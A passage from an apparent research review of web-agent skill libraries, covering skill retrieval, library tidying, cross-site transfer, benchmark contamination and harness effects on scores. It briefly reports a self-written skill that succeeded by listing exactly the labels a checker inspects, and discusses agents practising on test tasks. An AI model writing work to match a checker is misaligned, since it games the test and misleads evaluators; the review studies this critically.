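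A hybrid agent could in principle solve more tasks than either method alone. On ServiceNow, the API agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks that the browser agent didn't, and the browser agent solved 51 that the API agent didn't. A hybrid that always chose the right method would have solved 89.1% of the tasks. Some of that potential gain is probably luck, since the better of two attempts will usually beat a single one.

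The hybrid based on Sonnet solved 72.1% of tasks, slightly less than either method alone. It used the browser for 82% of its actions despite a prompt to prefer the command line for data. It sometimes took 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list through the menu, while the API agent put the filter into a single URL. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.0% on ServiceNow as a hybrid, compared with 79.1% using the API alone, but at a higher cost.

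Saving notes can help an agent even when an API is documented. When Bechard and colleagues let the Sonnet API agent save notes as it worked through the tasks, its success rate rose by 3.4 points on ServiceNow and 5.3 on ERPNext, and its average cost on ServiceNow fell by 44%. Most of the notes covered pitfalls, such as a field name that differs from its label on the page or a setting that does the opposite of what its name suggests. On GitLab, whose API was already familiar to the model, the agent wrote only two files of notes, and its success rate rose by 1.6 points.

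## Retrieving, combining and repairing stored skills

A skill that works when the agent saves it can be useless later if the agent can't find it among hundreds of others or if the website has changed.

### What goes wrong as a library grows

An agent that saves a skill after every success will save many skills for the same job. In *SCAFFOLD*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a library grow unchecked on WebArena and ended up with about 470 skills, most of them near-copies such as `login_v1`, `login_v2` and `login_with_email`. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) warns that saving a separate skill for each demonstration can also produce copies that contradict each other. The paper's system merges repeated demonstrations and links related skills, so that a general skill for filling in forms points to a specialized one for payments.

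A larger library also makes it harder to pick the right skill. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes an experiment in which accuracy in choosing skills fell from 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills to 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The skills weren't specific to websites, but web libraries reach similar sizes. SkillWeaver, for example, wrote about 88 functions per site. In *SkillZip* (2026), one retrieval method returned a similar but wrong skill 8.5% of the time with a library of 200 skills and 48.2% with 100,000.

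Some skills fit only the task they came from. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues give the example of an AWM workflow for finding gaming accessories, which starts by opening the shop's Video Games category. The remaining steps would work for any product.

Code can also break on the site where the agent wrote it. ASI's functions often identify buttons and fields by their numbers in the accessibility tree. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* points out that these numbers can change whenever the page updates, so a function's first click may make the numbers in its later steps wrong. The function may then raise an error, do nothing or press the wrong button. An agent that works one click at a time avoids this problem because it reads the page again before each action.

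### Finding skills by page

WebXSkill (Wang, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) uses the agent's current page to narrow the choice of skills, since a skill for searching a shop is no use on the checkout page. Wang, Wu and colleagues built its WebArena library from attempts at 2,500 synthetic tasks, including failed attempts, because the steps before a failure may still be worth saving. A language model picks out useful sequences of three to six actions from these attempts and replaces specific values with parameters.

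For each candidate, WebXSkill gives the model the 20 most similar skills in the library, and the model chooses whether to add the candidate, skip it or use it to update an existing skill. WebXSkill then runs each skill and discards those that fail. This left 591 skills for the five sites.

WebXSkill files each skill under a URL pattern, with `*` for the parts that vary. For example, `gitlab/*/*/-/issues/*` covers the issue pages of every GitLab project. When the agent opens a page, the system:

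1. collects the skills filed under that exact address, then those under matching patterns, starting with the most specific;
2. removes any skill whose buttons or fields aren't on the page;
3. shows the agent up to 20 of the remaining skills.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on 154 WebArena tasks, using the same 591 skills for each retrieval method. The agent solved 69.5% of the tasks when the system selected skills by URL pattern, 65.6% when it matched them to the page's structure, and 59.1% when it searched the whole library. GPT-5 solved 59.7% without any skills, so URL patterns added about ten percentage points, while searching the whole library did not help.

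Checking that skills run mattered even more. When Wang, Wu and colleagues skipped that check, success fell to 55.2%, lower than with no skills.

With good retrieval, the success rate kept rising as the library grew, but by less and less. It rose from 62.8% with 105 skills to 68.8% with 474. The last 117 skills added only 0.7 percentage points, or about one task.

### Running a skill or following its steps

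WebXSkill stores each skill as a series of browser actions with a written explanation of every step. In grounded mode, one of two ways to use a skill, the agent calls the skill and the software carries out all the steps. The explanations stay visible, and if the call fails, the agent is prompted to continue with ordinary browser actions.

In guided mode, the agent reads the steps and performs them itself, so it can adapt when they are incomplete. In one task, the agent had to change the shipping address on an order, but the skill didn't cover the menu for choosing a state. The agent noticed that the state was still wrong, reopened the form and selected New York.

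On 11 of WebVoyager's live sites, GPT-5 solved 71.9% of the tasks without skills, 82.7% in guided mode and 86.1% in grounded mode. Wang, Wu and colleagues left out the other four because site changes or CAPTCHAs had invalidated the tasks there. A language model scored the attempts, but on Online-Mind2Web, grounded mode raised the success rate by 10 to 14 points with each of three judges, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lenient judge.

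The better mode depends on the model:

| Model | WebArena, grounded | WebArena, guided | WebVoyager, grounded | WebVoyager, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.5% | 68.8% | 86.1% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.1% | 57.8% | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48.7% | 53.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.2% | 49.4% | 71.9% | 84.9% |

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit from grounded mode and weaker ones from guided mode. They found Qwen3.5-122B less reliable at recovering when a skill failed partway through. Model size alone doesn't predict which mode works better, since the newer Qwen3.6-35B did better with grounded skills than the larger Qwen3.5-122B.

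On WebArena, the two modes differ by only one task for GPT-5 and two for Qwen3.6-35B, so those differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference is on WebVoyager, where Qwen3.5-9B gained 13 points from guided mode.

GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-122B both did worse when they chose the mode themselves (66.2% and 42.2%) than in either fixed mode. Both chose grounded mode more than 96% of the time. A developer would probably do better to test both modes and pick one for each model.

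Better skills would prevent only some of the remaining failures. In 38% of GPT-5's failed tasks in grounded mode, the skills ran correctly but the agent made a mistake afterwards. In another 36%, the agent never called a skill.

### Combining skills and removing duplicates

SCAFFOLD, from September 2026, tries to stop a library from filling up with narrow or duplicate skills. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts tasks, a language model writes skills from the successful attempts, and the system trains the agent's own model on the results.

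SkillWeaver writes each function from a single attempt. SCAFFOLD instead groups successful attempts at similar requests on the same site and writes a skill only when a group has at least two. The language model compares the attempts and turns whatever differs between them into parameters. The new skill must then work on a held-out example from the same group.

Skills can call other skills. He, Zhang and colleagues measure how many layers this creates with

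d = 1 + the greatest depth of any skill it calls

where d is the depth of the new skill, and a skill made only of basic actions has depth 1. In their example, `search_and_filter` calls basic skills for clicking and typing, so its depth is 2. `checkout_cheapest_in_category` calls `search_and_filter`, which gives it a depth of 3. A later skill, `restock_pantry`, has a depth of 4 and calls the checkout skill in a loop, so one call by the agent can lead to several purchases.

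He, Zhang and colleagues write that SkillWeaver doesn't support skills that call other skills, but in the examples from Zheng and colleagues, `apply_multiple_filters` calls three other learned functions. He, Zhang and colleagues treat SkillWeaver as equivalent to SCAFFOLD without its four additions, one of which lets skills call other skills. If their rerun of SkillWeaver prevented such calls, its score in the comparison may be too low.

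#### Deciding which skills are worth keeping

Every second round, SCAFFOLD tidies the library using a principle called minimum description length. The best library is the one that gives the shortest total description of the skills and the agent's past successes:

F(L) = Σ |σ| + Σ min |parse(ζ | L)|

Here L is the library, σ is a skill and ζ is a successful attempt. The first sum is the total length of the skills. The second is the total length of the attempts after rewriting each one as briefly as possible with the skills in L.

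SCAFFOLD measures the length of skills in tokens, but this example counts actions for simplicity. Suppose ten attempts all include the same five-action search. Written out in full, the searches take 10 × 5 = 50 actions. Storing the search as a skill reduces the total to 15, with 5 actions for the skill and 1 for each call. If only one attempt includes the search, the total is 6 actions with the skill and 5 without, so by the formula it is better to drop it. If two attempts include it, the total is 7 with the skill and 10 without, so the skill is worth keeping.

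Trying every possible library would take too long, so SCAFFOLD looks for three kinds of improvement. It merges two skills if they almost always lead to the same result, keeping the shorter one. If at least three skills contain the same sequence of three or more actions, it can move that sequence into a new skill that those skills call. It also removes skills that no successful attempt has used in the last two rounds, unless another skill depends on them.

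SCAFFOLD accepts a change only if it makes F smaller and doesn't lower the success rate on a separate set of tasks. The removal rule can keep a skill with one recent use even though the formula would drop it.

Tidying reduced the library from about 470 skills to 181. The share of skills used in at least two tasks rose from about 21% to 64%.

#### Training the model on its skills

A skill library normally leaves the model unchanged. SCAFFOLD also fine-tunes the model on its successful attempts, including which skills it called and when. He, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on WebArena with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read screenshots, and removed one part of SCAFFOLD at a time.

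| System | WebArena success rate |
|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | 29.1% |
| SCAFFOLD without training the model | 34.7% |
| SCAFFOLD without skills that call skills | 36.4% |
| SCAFFOLD with skills from single attempts | 38.1% |
| SCAFFOLD without tidying the library | 39.6% |
| Full SCAFFOLD | 42.7% |

The full SCAFFOLD system beat SkillWeaver by 13.6 points on the same 7B model, but SkillWeaver doesn't train its model. Without training, SCAFFOLD led by 5.6 points, which is a better estimate of what its skill library adds. SCAFFOLD also used the benchmark's checker to select the attempts it learned from. When a language model judged the attempts instead, the full system scored 40.2%.

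When He, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on the same attempts but replaced each skill call with its basic actions, it scored 38.6%. About half of the eight-point gain from training therefore depends on showing the model which skills to call.

Tidying affects accuracy by about three points, less than the other parts do. It may be more useful to someone who has to inspect the library, since 181 skills are easier to check than 470.

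### When a page changes

Software testers have long had a similar problem with recorded tests. Chen and colleagues note that these tests usually break because a website's elements or page structure change, rather than because a feature disappears. Testing tools can often find the right button again from its appearance or its position in the page's structure.

Learned skills can also fail in ways that recorded tests don't. The agent decides when to call a skill, so it may use working code in the wrong situation. A skill can also fail because of the site's state while it runs. Chen and colleagues argue that no repair to the stored code can anticipate that state, so they adapt how the agent executes skills and leave the library unchanged.

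SCAFFOLD makes its skills less dependent on a page's code. A skill can refer to "the search input", and a small vision-language model finds that element on the current page. To test this, He, Zhang and colleagues shuffled hidden labels in the page's code, such as element IDs and CSS classes, each time a page loaded. SCAFFOLD's success rate fell from 42.7% to 40.6%, while that of a version relying on fixed labels fell from 41.2% to 33.5%. SkillWeaver's success rate fell from 29.1% to 24.7%.

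This test did not change the visible text or layout, so it was easier than a real redesign. On the redesigned sites that Chen and colleagues used, SkillWeaver lost about half of its successes.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* argues that calling a model at every step inside a function would remove most of the efficiency gain. SCAFFOLD's results suggest that using a small model can avoid this. Each search for an element used about 1,500 tokens, while a normal agent decision used about 12,000. SCAFFOLD used 79,000 tokens per successful task, compared with 118,000 for SkillWeaver. Saving each element's location and searching again only when the saved location no longer matched cut searches from 7.1 to 2.7 per task, with almost no loss of accuracy.

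#### Repairing the stored skill

After running a skill, SCAFFOLD checks whether the page is in the expected state. If it isn't, SCAFFOLD retries the skill once, and if that also fails, it lets the agent continue without the skill. It withdraws any skill that succeeds in fewer than 60% of its last 20 uses and writes a replacement from new attempts.

SCAFFOLD could be slow to withdraw a broken skill that the agent rarely calls. If a redesign completely broke a skill that had always worked, the skill would have to fail nine times before SCAFFOLD withdrew it. WebArena's sites hardly change, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well this would work on live websites.

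Repairs work much better when the model is given the exact fault. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tested this on agent skills in general, which can break when a setting or login procedure changes. A model fixed 78% of broken skills in one round when given the specific fault, with the old and new values if known, but only 10% when told just that "the skill is stale". For simple value changes, the system checks that the skill contains the new value and not the old one, but this doesn't prove that the repaired skill works.

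An agent that works around a broken button may finish its task but face the same problem next time. *ContractSkill* (2026) repairs the stored web skill itself, so later attempts and other models can use the corrected version.

### Using skills on other websites

Many websites offer the same functions through different pages. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether skills carry over between such sites. They took the skills that ASI and AWM had learned on WebArena's shop, forum and map and tried them on Target, Reddit and Google Maps, using ten requests for information for each pair of sites.

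| Live site | No skills | AWM | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Reddit | 40.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| Google Maps | 63.3% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

ASI did better than AWM on Target and Reddit, while AWM did slightly better on Google Maps. With only ten requests per site, the differences on Target and Google Maps amount to one request or less. ASI took fewer steps than AWM on all three sites.

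ASI's `search_product` worked on Target because its steps are general and the agent supplies the number that identifies the search box. The function for sorting products failed because it was written for a drop-down menu, but Target uses a sidebar. The agent often recognised that a skill wouldn't work and rarely tried it.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues also let the agents update their skills on the new sites. This raised AWM's success rate on Reddit to 63.3%, but the other success rates stayed the same. ASI took slightly fewer steps.

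#### Separating the goal from the site's code

*PolySkill* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates what a skill does from how it does it on each site. The system creates a general class for each type of website, such as `AbstractShoppingSite`, which lists functions like `search_product`, `add_to_cart` and `checkout`. Separate code implements these functions for Amazon, Target and Walmart. A longer skill that combines the functions needs to be written only once, because it can call the current site's version of each.

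The list also gives the agent a plan for exploring a new shop, which is to work out how to search and how to add something to the cart.

Yu and colleagues tested PolySkill on Mind2Web with GPT-4.1, using a language model to judge whole tasks.

| System | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 53.8% | 56.2% | 62.3% |
| ASI | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.3% |
| PolySkill | 55.4% | 57.6% | 60.1% |
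| ASI, learning during the test | 59.4% | 58.7% | 62.1% |
| PolySkill, learning during the test | 63.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |

PolySkill always did better than ASI. In new domains, however, it did worse than an agent with no skills unless it kept learning during the test, and even then it was only 1.1 points ahead.

In tests on real shopping sites, success also depended heavily on the code for each site. After PolySkill explored only Amazon, its success rate rose from 47.3% to 69.5% on Amazon, but only from 60.5% to 61.5% on Target. After it explored only Target, its success rate rose by 16.5 points on Target and 1.2 points on Amazon. A shared list of functions may help an agent learn a new site, but the agent still has to learn that site.

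The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many of PolySkill's skills are useful on unseen websites. The reuse rate is 31% in the introduction, but 73% of skills transfer according to the conclusion. The Amazon and Target results fit the lower figure better.

Keeping separate code for each site also helps an agent maintain its performance on earlier sites. After ASI's agent learned skills on Amazon and Target, it did worse on the WebArena shop where it had started. PolySkill's agent stayed stable there and finished 4.9 points ahead of ASI's.

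#### One skill for many sites

SCAFFOLD instead uses the same code on different sites, finding each element from its description. He, Zhang and colleagues had it learn on one live website and then tested it on another. It solved 35.9% of tasks on average, compared with 16.6% for SkillWeaver. Some of this difference may come from training the model rather than from the skills. Transfer was weaker when SCAFFOLD had learned only on GitHub, whose pages for code and issues have little in common with a shop's pages.

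SkillMigrator, the system in *Beyond Domains* (2026), also tries to reuse skills across sites. It looks for skills with a similar pattern of interaction, even if they come from a different kind of website.

WebXSkill's written steps transferred surprisingly well to new sites. In guided mode, GPT-5 solved 85.1% of the WebVoyager tasks using skills from WebArena alone and 82.7% using skills from the live sites themselves. On the BBC and Cambridge Dictionary sites, both sets of skills raised the success rate by the same amount, about 16 points.

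Wang, Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that step-by-step guidance transfers to other websites. But WebArena has no news site or dictionary, so it's unclear which site-specific procedures could have helped. The agent may have benefited from general advice about using web pages, or just from having written steps in its prompt, which may also be why AWM's randomly chosen workflows helped on Mind2Web. Giving the agent irrelevant skills would help separate these explanations.

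## How much of the gain is learning

An agent with a skill library may outscore one without it because it has acquired procedures that carry over to new tasks, which is what people usually mean by learning. It may also score higher because it practised on the test itself, or because the researchers gave it a better harness along with its skills. Most published scores don't separate these three sources of gain.

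### Practising on the test

AWM's online version and ASI learn from the test requests as they arrive. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues chose this for ASI because demonstrations collected in advance may not match what users later ask for. SkillWeaver and WALT explore each site beforehand without seeing the test tasks. WebXSkill learns from attempts at synthetic tasks, and its library excludes attempts from the benchmarks.

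AWM's agent attempts each task in the stream before learning anything from it, so it gets practice on tasks that resemble later ones rather than seeing the answers.

WebArena tasks can resemble one another very closely. Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 templates and filled in their blanks in different ways to get 812 tasks, an average of 3.4 per template. For an agent that works through the whole benchmark, 571 of the tasks (812 − 241, or 70%) are variations on one it has already tried. A routine learned on one task can therefore be reused on two or three near-copies. The average may be closer to four tasks per template, because Wang, Mao and colleagues ended up with 197 tasks, not 241, when they kept one per template.

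A rough calculation shows how much these near-copies could be worth. Suppose an agent solves a share p of tasks unaided and meets three tasks from each template. Suppose also that once it has solved one of the three, it solves every later one. Its expected score is then

(p + [1 − (1 − p)²] + [1 − (1 − p)³]) / 3

This comes to 52.3% when p is 32.7%, the score of ASI's agent without skills. ASI scored 40.4%, so near-copies could in principle account for its whole gain, even if they didn't help every time. It would be enough for one success to raise the agent's chance on the template's later tasks from 33% to 59%.

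The calculation treats the three tasks as independent, but tasks from one template tend to be easy or hard together, which reduces how much copying can help. They can also differ more than their wording suggests. Zhou and colleagues note that "Fork metaseq" takes a few clicks, while "Fork all repos from Facebook", from the same template, requires repeating those steps many times. Most of AWM's gain remained in the test with one task per template, so near-copies can't explain all of it.

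### A defence of learning during the test

The designers of these systems can reply that adapting during use is the ability they claim. The owner of an online shop may ask for the same sales report every Monday with a different date, and would want an agent that gets better at producing it. Zhou and colleagues suggested using WebArena to test agents that remember and reuse successful strategies. A benchmark without any repetition would leave out the situation in which such an agent is most useful.

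This is a good defence of the method but a weaker one of the size of the gain. The amount of repetition in WebArena depends on how many ways the annotators filled in each template, not on how often real users repeat similar tasks, so an eight-point gain on the benchmark doesn't predict the same gain in real use.

Different claims about learning also need different divisions of the tasks:

| Claim | The agent learns from | The test uses |
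|---|---|---|
| It improves as a user repeats similar requests | Earlier requests in the stream | Later requests from the same templates, scored separately from the first in each |
| It learns how a site works | Some of the site's templates | Other templates on that site, with the library frozen |
| It learns how to use a type of site | Some sites of that type | Other sites of that type, with the library frozen |

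Wang, Wu and colleagues came fairly close to the second of these with WebXSkill. For each of their 2,500 synthetic tasks, they found the most similar WebArena test task and had GPT-5 judge whether the two had similar goals and steps. They removed 196 close matches and rebuilt the library. GPT-5 then solved 68.8% of the 154 test tasks, one task fewer than the 69.5% it had solved before.

The opposite experiment used a library built from attempts at the test tasks. Compared with the synthetic library, GPT-5 called skills in 86% of tasks rather than 71% and averaged 8.1 steps rather than 9.3, but its success rate was slightly lower, at 68.2%. With a strong model and a broad library, practice on the test tasks seems to save steps without raising the success rate. That may not hold for ASI or AWM, which start with no skills.

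### Does SCAFFOLD train on its test?

The risk of overlap is greater for SCAFFOLD, because it trains the model as well as building a library. He, Zhang and colleagues evaluate it on all 812 WebArena tasks and don't describe any split between these and the tasks it learns from.

If the practice tasks and the test tasks are the same, the agent practised on the test for five rounds with the official checker scoring its attempts, and its 42.7% is closer to a training score than a test score. The agent reached 40.2% when a model replaced the official checker during learning, but that change wouldn't remove the overlap between practice and test tasks.

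Practice alone evidently helps a lot in this set-up. When He, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on its own successful attempts without a skill library, it solved 30.4% of the tasks. Without memory or skills, untrained agents using the same model solved at most 16.8%, and SkillWeaver solved 29.1%.

SCAFFOLD's results on Online-Mind2Web are better evidence that it learns something general, because He, Zhang and colleagues separated the learning tasks from the test tasks. They used websites from nine domains for learning and from three others (jobs, travel and government services) for testing. SCAFFOLD solved 43.5% of the held-out tasks, compared with 25.8% for SkillWeaver. Without training the model, SCAFFOLD solved 34.0%, so roughly half of its lead came from the library and the rest from training.

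### Running other systems' skills in a new harness

WebXSkill's paper also tries to separate skills from the harness. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared SkillWeaver and WALT in their original form with the same skills running inside WebXSkill, which chooses skills by page and shows the agent what each step does. These are the scores with GPT-5:

| What the agent has | WebArena success rate |
|---|---|
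| No skills | 59.7% |
| No skills, but up to three actions per step | 63.0% |
| SkillWeaver in its original form | 37.4% |
| WALT in its original form | 42.9% |
| SkillWeaver's skills inside WebXSkill | 59.7% |
| WALT's skills inside WebXSkill | 62.3% |
| WebXSkill with its own skills | 69.5% |

In their original form, both systems score far below a plain agent. Moving their skills into WebXSkill raises the scores by 22.3 and 19.4 points. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that their way of organising and presenting skills also improves other researchers' skill libraries.

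However, the scores for the original systems probably don't come from the same 154 tasks. SkillWeaver's forum score of 30.2% matches 32 of the 106 forum tasks in the full benchmark, but no whole number of the 19 in the subset. Its scores on the other four sites also match whole numbers of tasks on the full benchmark, and its overall score of 37.4% is the plain average of the five site scores. WALT's scores don't fit the subset either. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from an easier set of tasks.

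The results with Qwen3.5-122B are another reason to doubt that WebXSkill's harness improves weak libraries in general. SkillWeaver scored 43.8% in its original form and 43.5% inside WebXSkill, and WALT scored the same both ways on every site.

Comparisons between rows that share a harness are more reliable. GPT-5 completed as many tasks with SkillWeaver's library as with no skills, four more out of 154 with WALT's, and 15 more with WebXSkill's own. Letting the plain agent take up to three actions per step added five tasks without any learning. In the results of Wang, Wu and colleagues, both transplanted libraries score slightly below this multi-action agent, although the text of their paper says the transplanted skills surpass it.

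The paper also tests rivals to its own system, in a harness designed around that system's skills. WALT's library had only 41 tools for all five sites, compared with 591 skills in the paper's library. WALT did better in its own ablation, where the tools alone added four points for GPT-5-mini on a different benchmark. An independent rerun would be more convincing than either result.

Even WebXSkill's own gain depends heavily on how the skills are presented to the agent. When Wang, Wu and colleagues removed the written explanation of each step but left the programs unchanged, GPT-5's success rate fell to 60.4%, only one more task solved than with no skills.

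### The harness tax

Changing the harness can move a score even further when no skills are involved. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 55 desktop tasks from OSWorld, using 126 versions of a harness. The versions differed in how the model had to write its actions, how much of its history it could see, and the number and size of its screenshots.

In one comparison, only the action interface differed. One version had a single tool for all actions and gave positions on a scale from 0 to 999. The other had separate functions, such as `click` and `drag`, and gave positions in pixels.

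| Model | Single tool | Separate functions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 81.6 | 28.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.7 | 87.7 |

A researcher who used only one of these interfaces would conclude that one model was far better than the other, but which model seemed better would depend on the interface.

Some of the failures happened before the model began the task. Qwen was asked to insert an audio file into a presentation, but it wrote `x=[780]` where the separate functions required the plain number 780. The harness rejected three such attempts without explaining the error, then ended the run with a score of zero. When Qwen had the single tool instead, it inserted the file and saved it. When Zhao and colleagues told models what was wrong with their format in a further test, the models recovered from the vast majority of these errors.

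A skill library also changes the action interface. A function such as WALT's `search_listings` may help because it contains knowledge about the site, or because one call is easier for the model to write than a series of clicks. Skills can also introduce new ways to fail. In one of WebXSkill's examples, the agent's first call to a skill for posting on a forum failed because its arguments were formatted incorrectly, and the second call worked.

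The newest models differ in how much their scores depend on the harness. Excluding the best and worst tenth of harnesses, GPT 6 Astra's scores ranged from 84 to 94 and Claude Fable 5's from 52 to 88. GPT 6 Astra still fell to 58 in its worst harness. A difference of a few points between two skill-learning papers therefore means little if they used different harnesses, even with the same model.

### Skills that models write for themselves

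If agents learn something useful, the skills they write should help roughly as much as skills written by people. Several studies in 2026 tested this, though on terminal tasks rather than websites.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight areas, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. Each task has human-written skills and a program that checks the result. A skill has to cover a class of problems, and an automated check rejects any that contains a task's expected output or specific file names. Without that rule, an agent could score well by reading the answer in its skills. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

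Li and colleagues also tested self-written skills for three of the combinations. In one session, the agent studied the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. Yan and colleagues made a similar comparison for OpenSkill, which searches public documentation and tests its own skills. *Skill∞* (2026), whose system also improves skills automatically, reports a similar comparison.

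| Study | Model | No skills | Self-written | Improved automatically | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | – | 61.2% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | – | 66.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | – | 60.8% |
| Yan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.5% | 23.9% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT 5.2 | 25.0% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 44.8% |
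| *Skill∞* | – | 45.5% | 42.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), SkillsBench's tasks have changed between versions, so these scores can be compared within a study but not between studies. Self-written skills lowered the score in five of the six rows. The average loss was much smaller on an early version of SkillsBench, at 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills.

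The large losses in the newer version reflect more than the quality of the skills. Li and colleagues examined some of the most extreme cases and found that in ten of twelve attempts with GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the agent never looked at the skills. Ignoring the skills can't explain the 11-point drop in scores, since an agent that ignores them should do about as well as one without any. With Claude, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the agent needed for the task.

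Other skills contained errors stated as fact. One gave the unit of a 3D scan as millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed that task's checker to also accept the answer calculated in millimetres, so the task may have been ambiguous.

The clearest success for a self-written skill came from exposure to the test. The agent wrote the skill inside the environment that the checker would later inspect. The skill named the exact parts of the app that needed fixing and listed every label the checker looked for. It beat the human-written skill on that task but would be useless on another app.

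### What a skill has to add

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why self-written skills help so little. Six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, rewrote skills by human experts 30 times. They were told to find problems and improve the text, but saw no tasks or results. The average success rate on SkillsBench was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite and 14.6 points lower after 30.

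To see what the rewriting removed, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills of its own from a one-sentence topic, and checked which parts of the expert's skill also appeared in them. After the 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the parts that appeared in all ten remained, compared with 23.1% of the parts that appeared in none.

A skill is useful mainly for what the model wouldn't have written on its own. On SkillsBench, restoring the lost parts that the model never wrote on its own recovered most of the lost success rate, about twice as much as restoring the other lost parts.

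A web agent can find such things out by exploring a site, whereas the models in this experiment had only the text. WALT's agent, for example, discovered that a classifieds site uses the number 7 for bikes, which no model could work out from general knowledge of online shopping. The agents in SkillsBench could inspect their environment but were told not to solve the task, so they had less chance to discover what works. OpenSkill's results fit this explanation, since its skills came close to human-written ones once it could look up facts and test what it wrote.

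### Whether stronger models still gain

Strong models still gain from human-written skills. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 scored highest and gained 15.8 points in one harness and 19.7 in another. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained 4.1 points. But Claude Opus 4.8, one of the stronger models, gained only 8.4, so a model's strength doesn't predict its gain well.

The harness affects the gain as well as the starting score. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 solved about the same share of tasks in Claude Code (43.0%) and OpenHands (42.1%). With the same skills, it gained 18.2 percentage points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

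*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 22 points across 19 combinations of model and harness, using about 500 published skills. Skills also brought small models much closer in performance to the largest ones from the same developer. However, the framework generates its tasks from the skills' content, so every task has a matching skill. Real agents often have to find the right skill first. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, and again when the researchers added irrelevant ones.

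Expert skills also still help newer models. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the original skills raised the six models' average accuracy from about 71% to 86% on logic questions and from 81% to 90% on medical calculations.

The evidence is thinner for skills that web agents learn by themselves, and most of it concerns older models. WebXSkill's library helped GPT-5, but SkillWeaver's functions didn't. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models probably need even less help with routine searches and forms.

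None of these experiments fully separates the effect of a skill's content from the effect of a longer prompt. Li and colleagues suggest comparing skills against irrelevant text of the same length. A similar control for web agents would be a library of working functions from an unrelated site, tested with the same harness and number of steps.

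## Whether skipping the interface invalidates the test

An agent that has learned a lot about a site may find the cheapest blue kayak by calling the site's server instead of browsing its pages. If this happens on a test of web browsing, one could reject the correct answer because the agent didn't browse, or accept it because the agent did what the task asked.

### The two arguments

The argument for throwing it out has three premises:

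1. The test exists to measure how well an agent uses an interface made for people.
2. A success is evidence of an ability only if the agent used that ability to get it.
3. An agent that skips the interface doesn't use that ability.

When an agent succeeds by skipping the interface, its success is therefore not evidence that it can use the interface. If enough of a score comes from such successes, the score is not a valid measure of interface use.

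The argument for accepting the result also has three:

1. The instruction names a result, such as a product in a wish list, and leaves the route open.
2. An agent that reaches the named result by means open to it has done the task.
3. People take shortcuts too. They bookmark search pages, edit addresses and use keyboard commands, and nobody says that they failed to use the site.

It follows that the success should count.

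These conclusions are compatible because the first is about what a score is evidence for, and the second is about whether the agent did the task. Someone who uses a hidden calculator on a mental arithmetic test gets the right answers but shows nothing about their mental arithmetic. The arguments conflict only when somebody treats one kind of score as the other, for example by citing the score of an agent that calls servers directly as evidence that a model can operate websites.

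Each argument also has a premise that holds for only some tests. Xue and colleagues aimed to measure interface use and told agents not to use Google Search, but WebArena accepted any valid path to the goal. An instruction can also limit the route, as when a user asks to see a page, because the page itself is then the result.

The comparison with people works well for URLs, since anyone can read the address bar, and a person who jumps to a results page still looks at that page. It is weaker for internal endpoints, because very few shoppers inspect a site's network traffic to find a product.

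Calling most real scores "void" is also too strong, because agents mix API calls with browsing. In the 2024 tests by Song and colleagues, the hybrid agent used both in 77.7% of the tasks, only the browser in 14.3% and only APIs in 8.0%. Its overall score of 38.9% is therefore good evidence of what an agent can do with both, but it doesn't measure either method alone.

### What a final state reveals about the route

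Suppose a checker looks only at the state of the site at the end, s, and the agent's answer, a. Its verdict is then some function

C(s, a)

Two routes that lead to the same s and a must get the same verdict. A polo shirt in a wish list is the same database entry whether the agent clicked a button or sent the request itself. A checker can tell the two apart only if it has a record of the route or if the route leaves a trace in the final state.

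A browser leaves one trace, the address it ends on. Whether this matters on WebArena depends on which of the benchmark's three kinds of check a task uses. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder benchmark that reuses these checks, describes the URL check as comparing the final displayed address with the correct one. According to *Secure-CUA* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from malicious content, the comparison covers the required path and query parameters.

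| WebArena check | What the checker compares | Can an agent pass without loading a page? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The agent's reply with a reference answer | Yes |
| URL | The browser's final address with the correct one | No |
| Page content | Chosen elements of a page with the expected values | Yes, if the checker opens the page itself |

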